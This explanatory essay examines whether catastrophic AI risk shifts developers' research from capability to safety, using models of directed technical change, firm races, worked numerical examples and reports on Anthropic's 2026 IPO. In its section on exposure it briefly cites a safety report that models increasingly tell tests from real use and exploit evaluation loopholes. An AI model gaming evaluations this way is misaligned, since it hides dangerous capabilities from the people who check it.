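# Does Exposure to Catastrophic Risk Redirect AI Developers' Research Toward Safety?

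## What it means for danger to change the direction of research

The economics of directed technical change explains which kinds of technology researchers work on, rather than how much research they do. For AI developers, the question is whether a laboratory that learns its systems are more dangerous than it had thought will devote its next hundred researcher-months to different work from its last hundred.

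The laboratory might move people from making models more capable to making them safer, or it might keep the current balance. It might also put more effort into capabilities because it believes a dangerous technology is safer under its own control than under a rival's. These responses are hard to tell apart from outside, because a growing laboratory can choose any of them and still truthfully report that it does more safety research than ever.

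In November 2026, on the day shares in Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, began trading, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that its talent "will need to be directed, even more so than it has already" towards checking that its systems are safe, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. His statement describes a change in direction but doesn't specify how much of that talent already does this work or how much should.

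### Share and amount

Research changes direction when the safety share, meaning safety research divided by all AI research, changes. Suppose a laboratory has 900 people making models stronger and 100 making them safer, and it doubles both teams. It now has 200 safety researchers, but its direction is the same because its safety share is still 10 percent.

When compute grows quickly, a laboratory can greatly expand its safety research without changing direction. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models laboratories racing towards systems that surpass human scientists. Each laboratory divides its compute (chips, data centres and electricity) among customers, capability research and safety research. In a worked scenario, whose figures are assumed rather than measured at any company, a laboratory at full speed puts half its compute into capability research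 and 5 percent into safety research, and its total compute doubles every six months. If those shares stay fixed for a year, the compute for safety research quadruples but the laboratory's direction does not change.

Safety's share also depends on whether the total includes compute used to serve customers. In that scenario, 5 percent of all compute is about 9 percent of research compute, because serving customers uses 45 percent of the total. If the laboratory shifted compute from customers to research, raising safety research from 5 to 6 percent of all compute and other research from 50 to 60 percent, safety would still receive about 9 percent of research compute.

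The safety share of research can also rise without anyone doing more safety work. If a laboratory pauses capability research and leaves its safety team unchanged, its safety share rises to 100 percent. The pause may be an excellent response to danger, but it only changes the pace of research.

A laboratory's average safety share also lags behind its decisions. Suppose one used 12,000 researcher-months last year, 1,200 of them on safety, and then assigns 30 of the next 100 to safety. The safety share of new work has tripled from 10 to 30 percent, but the running average has risen only to about 10.2 percent, so someone reading annual totals would not notice the change.

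### Safety research, capability research and the work in between

Safety research is technical work meant to make AI systems less likely to cause serious harm. An example is a detector that warns operators when a model receives inputs unlike anything in its training data. Capability research is technical work meant to make systems more capable, faster or cheaper, such as methods that let a model use more computing power on intermediate steps before it answers.

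Much research makes a system both safer and more useful or saleable, and is called dual-purpose research here. The standard example is training a language model on people's ratings of its answers. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, point out that users prefer smarter models, so a method that fits a model to users' preferences tends to make it smarter as well. They also distinguish two ways a model can become more truthful. It can be right more often, which is a matter of capability, or it can report its confidence accurately and avoid asserting what it does not believe, which is closer to safety.

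They propose measuring both effects. They show that ordinary image-recognition models get better at spotting anomalies as they become more accurate, so a team can improve its safety score just by building a more accurate model. Other methods improve anomaly detection with little change in accuracy, and only those shift the balance toward safety. A laboratory could therefore fill its safety team with people whose work doesn't change that balance.

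Researchers also disagree about which harms AI safety covers. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, argue that any project aimed at preventing or reducing harms from AI belongs to the field, including work on bias and privacy. They also document that many people in the field talk as if only catastrophes from future systems counted. The choice of definition affects whether research appears to have changed direction. If a laboratory responds to danger by moving ten people from privacy to preventing loss of control over its models, its number of safety researchers rises by ten under the narrow definition but stays the same under the broad one. The narrow definition seems more informative for a study of *catastrophic* danger, although applying it to real papers is hard.

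In economics, an externality is an effect on other people that the person causing it neither pays for nor gets paid for. A laboratory imposes one when it speeds up and so adds to a danger everybody shares. Hendrycks and Mazeika use the word more narrowly. They use "capabilities externalities" to mean gains in general capability that safety work produces as a side effect.

### Four things called exposure

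In ordinary risk analysis, exposure is the extent to which people or property are subject to a hazard. Hendrycks and Mazeika give the example of a chemical plant, where the builder can reduce exposure by putting the plant far from any town. This sense is not enough to explain the direction of research, because the people near the plant do not set its research budget. At least four different things are called exposure, and each can change without the others.

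One is the physical danger, meaning what the systems could in fact do. Another is the developer's belief about it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, warn that models now more often tell a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so that dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. Danger can then rise while belief stays flat. Belief can also move without any measured rise in danger. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. What moved those companies was a doubt they could not dismiss. (Adding a safeguard need not redirect research, either. It may only put to use a method that the company already had.)

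Experience does little to bring people's beliefs about catastrophic risk in line with the actual danger. The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture at the University of Tasmania, contrasts extinction with house fires. Insurers know from long records that about one house in 300 burns each year, while estimates of extinction risk rely on sparse evidence, models and expert judgement, and may well be too low.

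A company also doesn't hold a single belief. In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher resigned with the warning that leading laboratories were "gambling with our lives", and a colleague put the odds of human extinction from AI above 10 percent, as Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) recounts. The next month Anthropic's prospectus, the legal document a company gives investors before selling them shares, warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). The prospectus is weak evidence of what the company believes, because a company has reasons to either overstate or understate the danger in such a document. Lawyers write risk sections partly to protect against later claims by shareholders, which encourages overstatement, but a company selling shares also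 wants to look like a sound investment. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), thought the second motive had led the company to play the danger down quite a lot.

In the strict economic sense, a developer's exposure is how much it would lose, or believes it would lose, if the danger materialised. This differs from the size of the catastrophe, though the two are easily confused. In Gan's model, a disaster at any one laboratory wipes out what every laboratory owns. The laboratory that caused it loses everything but bears only part of the harm, because its rivals lose everything too. The model leaves out losses outside the industry. The borne share is the fraction of the total harm that falls on the developer responsible, and for a large enough catastrophe it is tiny even when the developer is ruined.

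In the remaining sense, public and legal pressure changes the direction of research. Moran (2026), in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, reports that a coalition of advocacy organisations is suing Anthropic, alleging that it and other developers knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm. A lawsuit can arrive when nothing about the models has changed. If developers then change their research, perhaps towards whatever work looks best in court, they are responding to pressure, and it would be wrong to attribute the change to the danger itself.

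### The developers

Private laboratories answer to their founders and investors and do not have to publish much about their spending. OpenAI was still private in September 2026, though Semafor reported that its lawyers were already working on a share offering. Outsiders studying such a company rely on its papers, its announcements and accounts from departing staff, and the company controls the first two.

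Listed technology firms such as Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, publish audited accounts. Accounting rules require them to report total research spending, but not to divide it between safety and capability, and their AI work is part of much larger businesses. A catastrophe would cost their shareholders a lot of money, but losing a product race would also do so, much sooner and more visibly.

SpaceX, by then a rocket and AI company, went public in June 2026, and Anthropic broke its IPO record in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Anthropic is unusual among listed companies. It is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. Its seven co-founders hold 50.1 percent of the vote and a trust elects four of its seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic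 opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), so public shareholders cannot outvote the founders or the trust. The company therefore has more room than most to act on its founders' beliefs about danger. Its filings show that it has committed about $895 billion to purchases and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. The same chips can serve customers, train a stronger model or run a safety experiment, so this total does not measure spending on safety research.

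University groups have no product to protect. They work for publications and grants, and they are by far the easiest developers to observe because they publish most of what they do. They also depend on funders. Hendrycks and Mazeika's paper acknowledges a fellowship from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. If a foundation grows more worried about catastrophic risk, it can redirect a department's research even when the researchers' beliefs have not changed.

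Open-weight developers release the trained parameters of their models, so anyone can run and alter them. These developers may be companies or universities, and Meta has been both a listed company and an open-weight developer. A developer cannot recall the weights after release, so safety work that depends on watching users is less useful to it than safety work that persists in the model itself. Gan finds that if every laboratory published its capability findings at once, none could get ahead and each would bear all the risk its research added. In practice, laboratories publish late and withhold some research, so they fall well short of this full and immediate disclosure.

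### Telling a response from a trend

The safety share may rise after an alarming discovery for unrelated reasons. Economists often address this problem with difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an exposed group with the change over the same period in a less exposed group.

Suppose that companies training the largest models raise their safety share from 8 to 13 percent in the year after the discovery, while university groups working on small models go from 8 to 11 percent. Three of the companies' five points look like a general trend, which leaves two points as the estimated effect of exposure.

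The subtraction works only if research in both groups would have changed by the same amount without the discovery, which is a strong assumption for AI. Universities hear alarming news at the same time as companies, and grant-makers may respond by funding more university safety research. That would make the companies' response look smaller than it was. No known study has measured the causal effect of danger on AI developers' research, by this method or any other.

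### Three views and where they part

One view is that rising danger makes safety research more valuable to the developer facing it. On this view, the developer shifts effort to safety if the value of doing so grows more than the value of further capability. A second view is that competition prevents this shift, because a developer that moves effort to safety loses its lead to a rival. A third is that companies fund only the safety research that earns money or keeps customers, however great the danger becomes.

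Much of the disagreement is about how much of the loss a developer would bear itself. The Australian Treasury lecture argues that markets left alone will produce too little safety, because spending on capabilities yields private gains while spending on safety yields largely social ones. One reply is that a company's executives would die in an extinction along with everyone else, a loss that doesn't appear on any balance sheet. It is still disputed whether a small fraction of an enormous loss, weighted by an uncertain probability, is enough to change a company's budget.

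Theory also does not settle whether rivals push a developer towards safety or away from it. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between safety and speed in reaching artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Splitting the industry among more firms shifts resources towards speed, and above a certain market size firms race even though they expect winning to leave them worse off. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) also finds that firms can race to deploy too early, but in its model a firm may instead hold back to learn at no cost from its rivals' experiments. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the company will not slow development unless the rest of the industry does. That fits the competitive view better than the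 other two, though a stated policy on pace is weak evidence of how a laboratory divides its researchers.

The views also differ on whether published safety work lowers catastrophic risk at all. If it does, a developer that publishes protects its rivals for free, which is good for the world but weakens the developer's private incentive to pay for the work. If it does not, even a large rise in the safety share would change only what the research is called, not the risk. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) states that nobody has measured the effect of safety research on hazard. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that the answer depends on how quickly developers replace their models, because replacing them twice as fast gives researchers half as long to use each generation for safety work.

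Gan has to assume how much a month of safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe, and fits that figure to another group's judgement of how far strict regulation would cut the risk. In the model, half of ordinary safety learning needs no dedicated compute, so quadrupling the safety share makes learning only one and a half times as fast. Giving safety a quarter of every laboratory's compute lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 53.6 percent, while slowing every laboratory to a common pace lowers it to 4.1 percent. Both results would change if the assumed figure were different.

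## The view that rising danger pulls research toward safety

The expectation that danger will redirect research rests on an old idea in economics, that researchers tend to work where an improvement is worth most. When something becomes more expensive, they look for ways to use less of it. Similarly, if losing control of a model would do more harm to the company that built it, better methods of control become more valuable to that company, and it will pay more people to look for them. The main difficulty is whether the company itself would bear the loss, and the theory is quite precise about that.

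### From scarce labour to dirty energy

The British economist John Hicks made the argument in 1932 in "Distribution and Economic Progress", a chapter of *The Theory of Wages*. He wanted to know why so many inventions saved labour and so few saved capital. His explanation was that capital had been growing faster than labour, which made labour relatively expensive. A change in relative prices, he wrote, "is itself a spur to invention, and to invention of a particular kind", namely the kind that economises on whatever has become expensive. He considered two other explanations but thought neither was enough. One was that labour-saving machines only seemed more common because they cause more social friction and so attract attention. The other was that the mechanical science of the previous two centuries happened to lead to heavy machinery, though radio, his standard example of a capital-saving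 invention, also came out of physics.

Hicks also noticed that businesses can respond to a price change without inventing anything. They can make different products that need less of the expensive input, or adopt a known method that was not profitable before. Only the search for new methods redirects research. An AI laboratory that withholds a product or switches on a filter it already has likewise responds without redirecting its research.

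An inventor also cares how many people will use the invention. Acemoglu (2002), in *Directed Technical Change*, distinguished this market size effect from the price effect. The price effect encourages inventions that help a scarce factor of production, because what that factor makes sells for more, while the market size effect encourages inventions that help an abundant factor, because they have more users. In a country with few engineers and many clerks, a tool for engineers helps produce something that sells at a high price, but a tool for clerks sells more copies. Which effect is stronger depends on the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily one factor can replace the other. If clerks can do most of what engineers do, a shortage of engineers hardly raises the price of their work, so the market size effect is stronger; otherwise, the price effect is.

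In *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (2012), Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues applied this to pollution. In their model, an economy makes its final product from a clean input and a dirty one, and producing the dirty input degrades the environment. In each period, every scientist chooses whether to work on clean or dirty technology. A scientist who succeeds improves a machine by a fixed percentage and holds a patent on it for one period.

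The fixed percentage matters because the same success adds more to a better machine. A 10 percent improvement adds 10 to a dirty machine of quality 100 but only 2 to a clean machine of quality 20. Because scientists build on earlier work, the technology with the head start offers larger gains, attracts more scientists and gets further ahead. Research is therefore hard to redirect even when both technologies could eventually do the same job equally well.

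Without government action, research in this economy stays with dirty technology until the environment passes a critical threshold. If clean and dirty inputs are good enough substitutes, a tax on dirty production combined with a subsidy for clean research redirects scientists to clean technology, and the government can withdraw both once clean technology is far enough ahead. A carbon tax alone could also do this, but a tax high enough to steer research as well as cut emissions would distort the economy more than necessary. Delay widens the gap between the two technologies, which lengthens the period of slow growth while clean technology catches up. With weaker substitutes, the policy has to be permanent. If the inputs are complements, so that each is of little use without the other, only an end to long-run growth avoids disaster.

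This model counts against the view that danger redirects research by itself. Its scientists don't change course even as the environment deteriorates to the point of disaster, because they don't pay for the damage. Taxes and subsidies do redirect them. Scarcity can too, if the dirty input uses up a resource like oil, because the price of oil rises as it runs out and makes clean research more attractive without any government action. Dechezleprêtre and Hémous (2022), in *Directed Technical Change and Environmental Economics*, review ample evidence that innovation responds to fuel and energy prices. Because that evidence is also about prices, it supports the AI version of the argument only to the extent that danger gives safety a price.

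### What would play these parts in AI

The nearest thing to a price for an AI developer is what it gains or saves from a little more safety, compared with what it gains from a little more capability. This could rise if customers refused an unreliable model, a court awarded damages or a regulator blocked a release. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) proposes requiring frontier AI companies to carry insurance against catastrophic risks, with insurers enforcing minimum safeguards. A company would then pay for the risk through its premiums before any harm occurred. But premiums would only reflect losses that an insurer might have to pay. They would leave out the risk of human extinction, because insurers don't expect to pay claims after it.

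Market size tends to favour capability research. A method that makes a model cheaper to run earns its developer money on every query. A safeguard against catastrophe also has a large potential market, since every copy of the model can use it, but customers have little reason to pay extra for protection that mostly benefits other people. Growth in AI use therefore raises the reward for capability research fairly reliably, but it raises the reward for safety research only when somebody pays for the safeguards.

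Accumulated knowledge gives capability research a further advantage, because stronger models help to build their successors. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* describes a scenario in which capability research becomes ten times as fast for the same compute as models advance from automating software engineering to outdoing top experts at nearly every intellectual task. The scenario assumes that safety research gets no such acceleration, which people in the industry dispute. The paper notes that Amodei thinks current models have already made safety research much more productive. If he is right, some of capability research's advantage carries over to safety research, whereas solar power got no such benefit from coal.

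Substitution is the hardest part of the environmental model to apply to AI. Solar electricity can replace electricity from coal, but nobody would buy an oversight tool instead of an AI model. Safety and capability look more like complements, which helps the view that danger redirects research. When capability advances faster than safety, safety becomes scarce and the price effect favours it, provided that buyers can recognise the scarcity. But complementarity also weakens the environmental model's most hopeful result, that a temporary push is enough, because that result requires good substitutes.

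A closer parallel to clean and dirty energy might be two ways of building equally capable systems, one easy to inspect and the other opaque. Those would be substitutes, and the argument about head starts would apply directly. Each year of work on the opaque design would make the inspectable one less attractive to the next researcher.

### A developer choosing its safety share

A small example shows how much depends on the borne share. The numbers are invented and only the pattern matters. A developer puts a share s of its research into safety and the rest into capability, and its gain is

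b√(1 − s) − λH·exp(−ks)

The first term is commercial value. It would equal b if all research went into capability, and the square root gives capability research diminishing returns. In the second term, H is the total expected harm to society if the developer did no safety research, λ is the share of that harm the developer bears, and k is the productivity of safety research. With k = 3, putting a quarter of research into safety cuts the expected harm by slightly more than half.

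The developer does best where a little more safety research would cost exactly as much as it saves:

b / (2√(1 − s)) = λHk·exp(−ks)

The left side is the commercial value the developer would lose, and the right side is the avoided harm that the developer would have borne itself. If the left side is already larger at s = 0, the developer does no safety research. All the results below use k = 3.

| b | λ | H | Best safety share | Expected harm remaining |
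|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 4 | about 24% | 1.9 |
| 10 | 1 | 8 | about 43% | 2.2 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| 20 | 1 | 8 | about 24% | 3.8 |

When the developer bears all the harm, doubling the danger raises the share of its research devoted to safety from about 24 to 43 percent, much as the view predicts, but the remaining harm still rises slightly. Each additional unit of safety research is less productive and displaces more valuable capability research, so the developer stops before offsetting all of the new danger.

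A developer with a borne share of one tenth does no safety research, even after the danger doubles. The first unit would cost it 5 and save it 1.2, or 2.4 after the doubling. H would have to pass about 16.7, more than four times its original value, before the developer did any. This developer uses the same formula as the company that nearly doubled the share of its research devoted to safety, though an observer might conclude that it ignores danger. A developer with a borne share of 0.3 would go from devoting none of its research to safety to devoting about 10 percent. The same alarming discovery can therefore produce a large response, a small one or none, and an average across companies would hide the difference.

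The bottom row of the table is probably the most relevant to AI, because an advance that makes a model more dangerous usually also makes it more valuable. If b doubles along with H, both sides of the equation double and the safety share stays at 24 percent. If b triples while H doubles, the share falls to about 13 percent, even though this developer bears all the harm. The view is about what happens when danger rises and commercial value doesn't, and real cases of that are hard to find. A falling safety share in a period of rising danger would therefore not refute it.

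The share of research devoted to safety can also be low because safety research works well. If k is 20 instead of 3, with b = 10 and λ = 1, doubling the danger raises the share only from about 13.5 to 17 percent, because a small amount of safety research removes most of the harm.

The example leaves out rivals and treats safety and capability research as entirely separate. Dual-purpose research would make the result less strict, because a developer that gains commercial value from its safety work gives up less by doing it. H in the formula is the harm the developer expects, which may differ from the physical danger.

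### What a planner would do

Several economists have worked out how much effort should go into safety if one imaginary decision-maker, called a planner, counted everyone's gains and losses. In the example's terms, a planner has a borne share of 1.

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, published an early version of this view in 2016, in *Life and Growth*. He imagined a society that divides its research between ideas that raise consumption and ideas that save lives. As people get richer, extra consumption adds less to their welfare, while their lives become more worth protecting. If the value of extra consumption falls quickly enough, the society moves research toward saving lives, and it may even slow or stop a risky technology. Growing wealth causes this shift, so it can happen even if the technology has become no more dangerous.

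Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, takes the development of AI as given and asks how much income to spend on making it safer. The planner gives up consumption now to improve the chance of being alive later. At the best level of spending,

spending ÷ consumption = effectiveness × risk × value of remaining life

where effectiveness is the percentage fall in the risk for each 1 percent rise in spending. US agencies value a life at about $10 million, which is roughly 180 times what an average American consumes in a year. With an effectiveness of 0.01 and a 1 percent risk, the product is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8 percent. Jones regards these as cautious inputs.

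His full model gives much larger figures. The baseline assumes a 1 percent extinction risk over ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending one year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The planner spends 15.8 percent of GDP each year for the decade. Halving the risk lowers this to 8.3 percent, and doubling it raises it to 23.2 percent. With the doubled risk, 1.20 percent remains after the spending, compared with 0.67 percent in the baseline, so this planner too responds to danger without fully offsetting it.

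Better safety methods can raise or lower the planner's spending. If a year's GDP would remove only a fifth of the removable risk, the planner spends 7.2 percent. If it would remove four fifths, the planner spends 12.5 percent, which is less than in the baseline because the job needs less money. When the risk is low enough, no spending is worthwhile, as was the case for the developer with a small borne share. With the other baseline values unchanged, a planner facing a 0.1 percent risk would spend nothing.

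Jones ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions, including extinction risks from 0 to 2 percent. He placed no value on future generations in these runs. Optimal spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP but was zero in a third of the runs. These figures cover every kind of mitigation. Nobody knows what such spending would achieve, so the 15.8 percent figure suggests that large budgets can be reasonable but is weaker evidence for any particular amount.

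In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) consider the case where stopping technological growth is dangerous too. Some risks come from having a technology, such as nuclear weapons, and last as long as society stays at that level of knowledge. If a given level carries a 1 percent yearly hazard, staying there for ten years adds 10 percentage points of cumulative hazard, while staying for five adds 5. Advancing faster can therefore reduce the total. A richer society will also sacrifice more consumption for safety, for the same reason as in Jones's 2016 model, so danger first rises with wealth and then falls, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve. In the December 2025 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the rate of technological growth that minimises risk is typically positive and may easily be high.

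Progress and wealth both push the planner towards safety, which seems to support the view that danger redirects research, provided the planner keeps adjusting policy. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safety policy follows a fixed timetable regardless of technology. Faster growth then raises cumulative hazard from a finite amount to an infinite one, and the chance of long-run survival drops to zero. The effect of speed is also ambiguous if the danger comes from developing something new, as it might when a laboratory trains a model with unknown properties.

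In these models, safety trades off against consumption in general. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, instead puts a regulator in charge of one laboratory's chips. The regulator tries to minimize the chance of catastrophe, but it can cut customers' service by only a limited amount and cannot delay any new capability by more than 12 months. The laboratory starts with the same split of compute as in Gan's racing model, with half in capability research. Extra compute for safety can come from capability research or from the compute that serves customers.

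If the compute comes from customers, new capabilities arrive on time, but customers get less service in the meantime. If it comes from capability research, safety researchers have more time before each new capability arrives, but customers wait longer for better models and for the compute that becomes free when the research is finished. The regulator's choice depends on how useful that freed compute will be. Gan finds that customers are the better source if they will get more than about 63.5 percent of all compute afterwards, and that capability research should contribute if they will get less.

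The size of the research budget matters too. Once capability research takes more than about 64 percent of compute, cutting it is the cheaper option even if customers could use everything it frees. Gan cites one frontier laboratory whose 2026 accounts put at least 73 percent of compute spending outside paying customers. (Not all of that need be capability research.)

In the main case, customers give up 11.5 percent of the services they would have received over the 18 months, and more of the safety work is done early. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent if the starting risk is lower. Capability research keeps all its compute, so the safety share of research rises without slowing the frontier.

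Gan and Jones also disagree about timing. Jones's society turns to safety as it grows richer. Gan's regulator wants safety research to come early, because knowledge gained early protects every later model and because the danger in his scenario ends after 18 months. If the danger continued, the case for doing so much of the research early would be weaker.

### Why a company would choose differently

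These calculations all concern what a society should be willing to pay, but a company's choice depends on what the company itself would lose, which is far less. At $10 million a life, Jones calculates, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person. That comes to about $34 trillion for 340 million Americans. A company worth $2 trillion, roughly Anthropic's value when its shares began trading, has an expected loss of $20 billion from a 1 percent chance of ruin. It therefore bears about 1/1,700 of the total loss, and even less if people in other countries count. In the worked example, a share of one-tenth was already too small to produce any safety research.

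Economic models of competing companies use the smaller stake. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), each of two rival firms tries to protect its profits, which a disaster would permanently end for both. A company's safety research may also do nothing to reduce the danger from a rival's AI models, whereas a planner can reduce the danger from every laboratory.

The executives' own lives are also at stake, so in their personal calculation the borne share is close to 1. Jones's model suggests how much that could matter. His figures are large even though they count only self-interest, because an ordinary person gains so much from staying alive. The founder of a successful AI company has even more reason to give up money for safety, since another billion dollars would change the founder's life very little.

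This is probably the best argument for expecting danger to redirect research without outside pressure. It applies mainly to companies whose founders hold enough votes to act on their own beliefs, and only if those founders think the danger is real and that their laboratory's research can change the odds of a catastrophe. A founder who believes rivals would cause the same catastrophe anyway has much less to gain from slowing down or moving researchers to safety work.

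*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* cites a survey of machine-learning experts that fits the idea that companies spend too little on safety. Seventy percent said safety research should have "more" or "much more" priority, up from 68 percent a year earlier. When one version of the question included biased AI, a common but less catastrophic problem, as an example of safety research, the total hardly changed but fewer people chose "much more". The paper takes this as a sign that catastrophic risks are more neglected, which is plausible but relies heavily on a change of wording. The answers also concern only the level of safety research, and a company that spends too little on it could still spend more when danger rises.

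If society wants more safety research than companies will choose, the environmental model suggests taxing the harm and subsidising the alternative. Jones describes the effects that AI laboratories have on others as "huge externalities" and asks whether a tax on GPUs, the chips that run AI models, should pay for safety research. Unlike a carbon tax, which applies to coal but not solar power, a GPU tax would apply equally to capability and safety experiments. It could slow both kinds of research, but any shift toward safety would have to come from how the government spent the revenue.

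### How much safety the extra research buys

Suppose a developer does respond to danger by moving resources. How much safer its models become depends on how quickly the extra resources produce new knowledge. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* assumes the following learning rate, measured against that of a laboratory with 5 percent of its compute in safety research:

learning rate = 0.5 + 0.5 × √(safety share ÷ 5%)

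The first 0.5 is what a laboratory learns without dedicated compute, for example by studying models already in use. The rest comes from dedicated compute, which has diminishing returns. If the laboratory stops all capability research and gives that compute to safety, the safety share rises from the ordinary 5 percent to 55 percent, and learning is 2.16 times as fast. If it also stops serving customers, the share reaches 100 percent, but learning is only about 2.74 times as fast as at 5 percent.

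The gain in safety is larger than the figure of 2.74 implies, because knowledge compounds. In the scenario, a month of ordinary safety research reduces all later hazard by 8.3 percent. A year at that rate cuts the hazard of any later model to about a third of what it would have been, and a year with all compute on safety cuts it to about one seventeenth.

Even that falls well short of what the scenario requires. Without protection, the final model's hazard would be about 57 times the ceiling set by the paper's regulator. Reducing it to the ceiling would take at least 17.2 months with all compute on safety research, leaving none for developing the model or serving customers. The regulator allows 30 months in total. If safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as the scenario assumes, no division of compute can meet both the ceiling and the deadline.

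The 20-to-2.74 comparison depends on two parameters in the formula, both of which the paper set to one half for illustration. If all learning depended on safety's share of compute, a 20-fold increase in that share would make learning about 4.5 times as fast. The formula also uses safety's share of compute rather than the amount, so a laboratory that quadruples its compute but keeps the same share learns no faster. This strong assumption makes redirection look more important than it would be if a larger laboratory could run more safety experiments.

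Under the same assumptions, a laboratory can do much better by changing the order of its work. The paper proposes putting everything into safety research first, then developing the models at the original pace, starting late. Compute doubles every six months, so a laboratory that starts a year late can keep that pace with an eighth of its chips instead of half, and use the rest for safety. If safety research is only 69 percent as productive as assumed, the lowest level at which this plan stays under the ceiling, the chance of catastrophe is 8 percent. Customers lose 13 percent of the value of five years' service, including everything they would have received in the first two years.

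## The view that competition keeps research on capability

Delaying capability research by a year to do safety research first works only if everyone else waits too. Otherwise, the laboratory that waits may lose its market and reduce the danger very little, because a rival will build the dangerous system anyway. On this view, a laboratory can be very worried about the danger and still keep its researchers on capability. Economic models of the race mostly support a weaker claim, that competition leaves developers doing too little safety work but they still do more of it when danger rises. That response disappears only under further assumptions, some of which are hard to believe.

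### Speed against safety

In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, speed raises a firm's chance of reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, while safety lowers the risk of "doom", an existential catastrophe, but delays arrival. In equilibrium, no firm wants to change its choice given the others' choices. A firm that does some of both therefore values its last researcher equally in either job. If that researcher would add more to the firm's prospects by working on speed, it would move people to speed until the difference was gone.

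As more firms enter, each devotes a larger share of its resources to speed, according to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work. If the industry has a fixed number of chips, dividing them among four firms instead of two moves some of them from safety to speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to end in doom.

Once the market passes a critical size, firms race at an expected loss, because a catastrophe would hit them whether or not they had taken part. A firm that drops out gives up its chance of winning but still faces most of the risk. As Dziuda put it, such firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". This would explain how an executive can sincerely warn about extinction while spending billions on AI. It would also explain why firms might ask for regulation, since a rule that slows everyone relieves each firm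 of the pressure to keep up.

Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but whether it raises or lowers the risk of doom depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical size. With only a few firms, more chips can lower the risk, because the firms use some of them for safety. A limit on computing power could therefore raise the risk in a concentrated industry.

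The fixed pool is a strong assumption. A laboratory can also take compute for safety from its customers, as the regulator does in Gan's study of one laboratory's chips, and then capability research loses nothing directly. (A company that serves fewer customers also earns less to spend on the race, so it doesn't escape the problem altogether.)

### A contest small enough to solve

A much simpler contest shows where the pressure comes from. Suppose n firms have equal resources, and each puts a share x of them into speed and the rest into safety. A firm's chance of winning is its speed divided by the total speed of all firms. The winner gets a prize worth 1 and keeps it with probability 1 − dx, where the danger d is the probability that a winner that had done no safety work would lose the prize. The losers get nothing. The numbers are invented.

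A firm that raises its speed by 1 percent raises its chance of winning by (1 − 1/n) percent, which is 0.5 percent with two firms and 0.75 percent with four. It also lowers its chance of keeping the prize, by dx/(1 − dx) percent. It stops adding speed when the two are equal:

1 − 1/n = dx / (1 − dx)

Solving for x gives

x = (n − 1) / ((2n − 1)d)

and if this comes to more than 1, the firm simply puts everything into speed.

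| Danger d | Firms | Share for speed | Share for safety | Chance that the winner loses the prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 67% | 33% | 33% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 86% | 14% | 43% |
| 0.6 | 2 | 56% | 44% | 33% |
| 0.6 | 4 | 71% | 29% | 43% |

When d is 0.5, going from two firms to four cuts the safety share by more than half. The firms still respond to danger, because when d rises from 0.5 to 0.6, two firms raise their safety share by a third and four firms double theirs. The more competitive industry therefore has a lower safety share but a larger proportional response. Both figures are needed to judge the effect of competition, since the share alone would suggest that the industry ignores danger and the response alone would suggest that competition does no harm.

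The last column stays the same as d rises because the firms slow down just enough to offset the extra danger. The offset is exact only because of the simple formula, and real firms could well offset less. Under the same formula, a single firm would put nothing into speed, because it wins however slow it is. A real monopolist would care about arriving early, but the contest leaves out any reward for that.

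It also leaves out any loss beyond the prize. A firm here is no worse off after a disaster than after a rival's victory, so it can never race at an expected loss. To change this, suppose a disaster costs every firm L, whoever wins. Then

x = (n − 1) / ((2n − 1 + nL)d)

and each firm's expected gain turns negative once n is greater than 2 + 1/L. If L is 1, so that a disaster costs each firm as much as the prize is worth, two firms each expect to gain 0.2, three expect to break even and four expect to lose about 0.09. A firm that left the four-way race would do worse still. Its expected loss would be 0.25, even after the other three had slowed down a little, so it stays in. This is a bare version of a critical market size. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues derive theirs in a model where resources and arrival times matter as well.

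With d at 0.5, the four firms racing at a loss put 45 percent of their resources into safety, compared with 14 percent when they had only the prize to lose. x still falls as d rises, so the firms still respond to danger. Evidence that firms race at an expected loss is therefore not evidence that they ignore danger. The size of the prize now matters too. If it doubled while the loss from disaster stayed the same, the four firms would cut their safety share from 45 to 33 percent.

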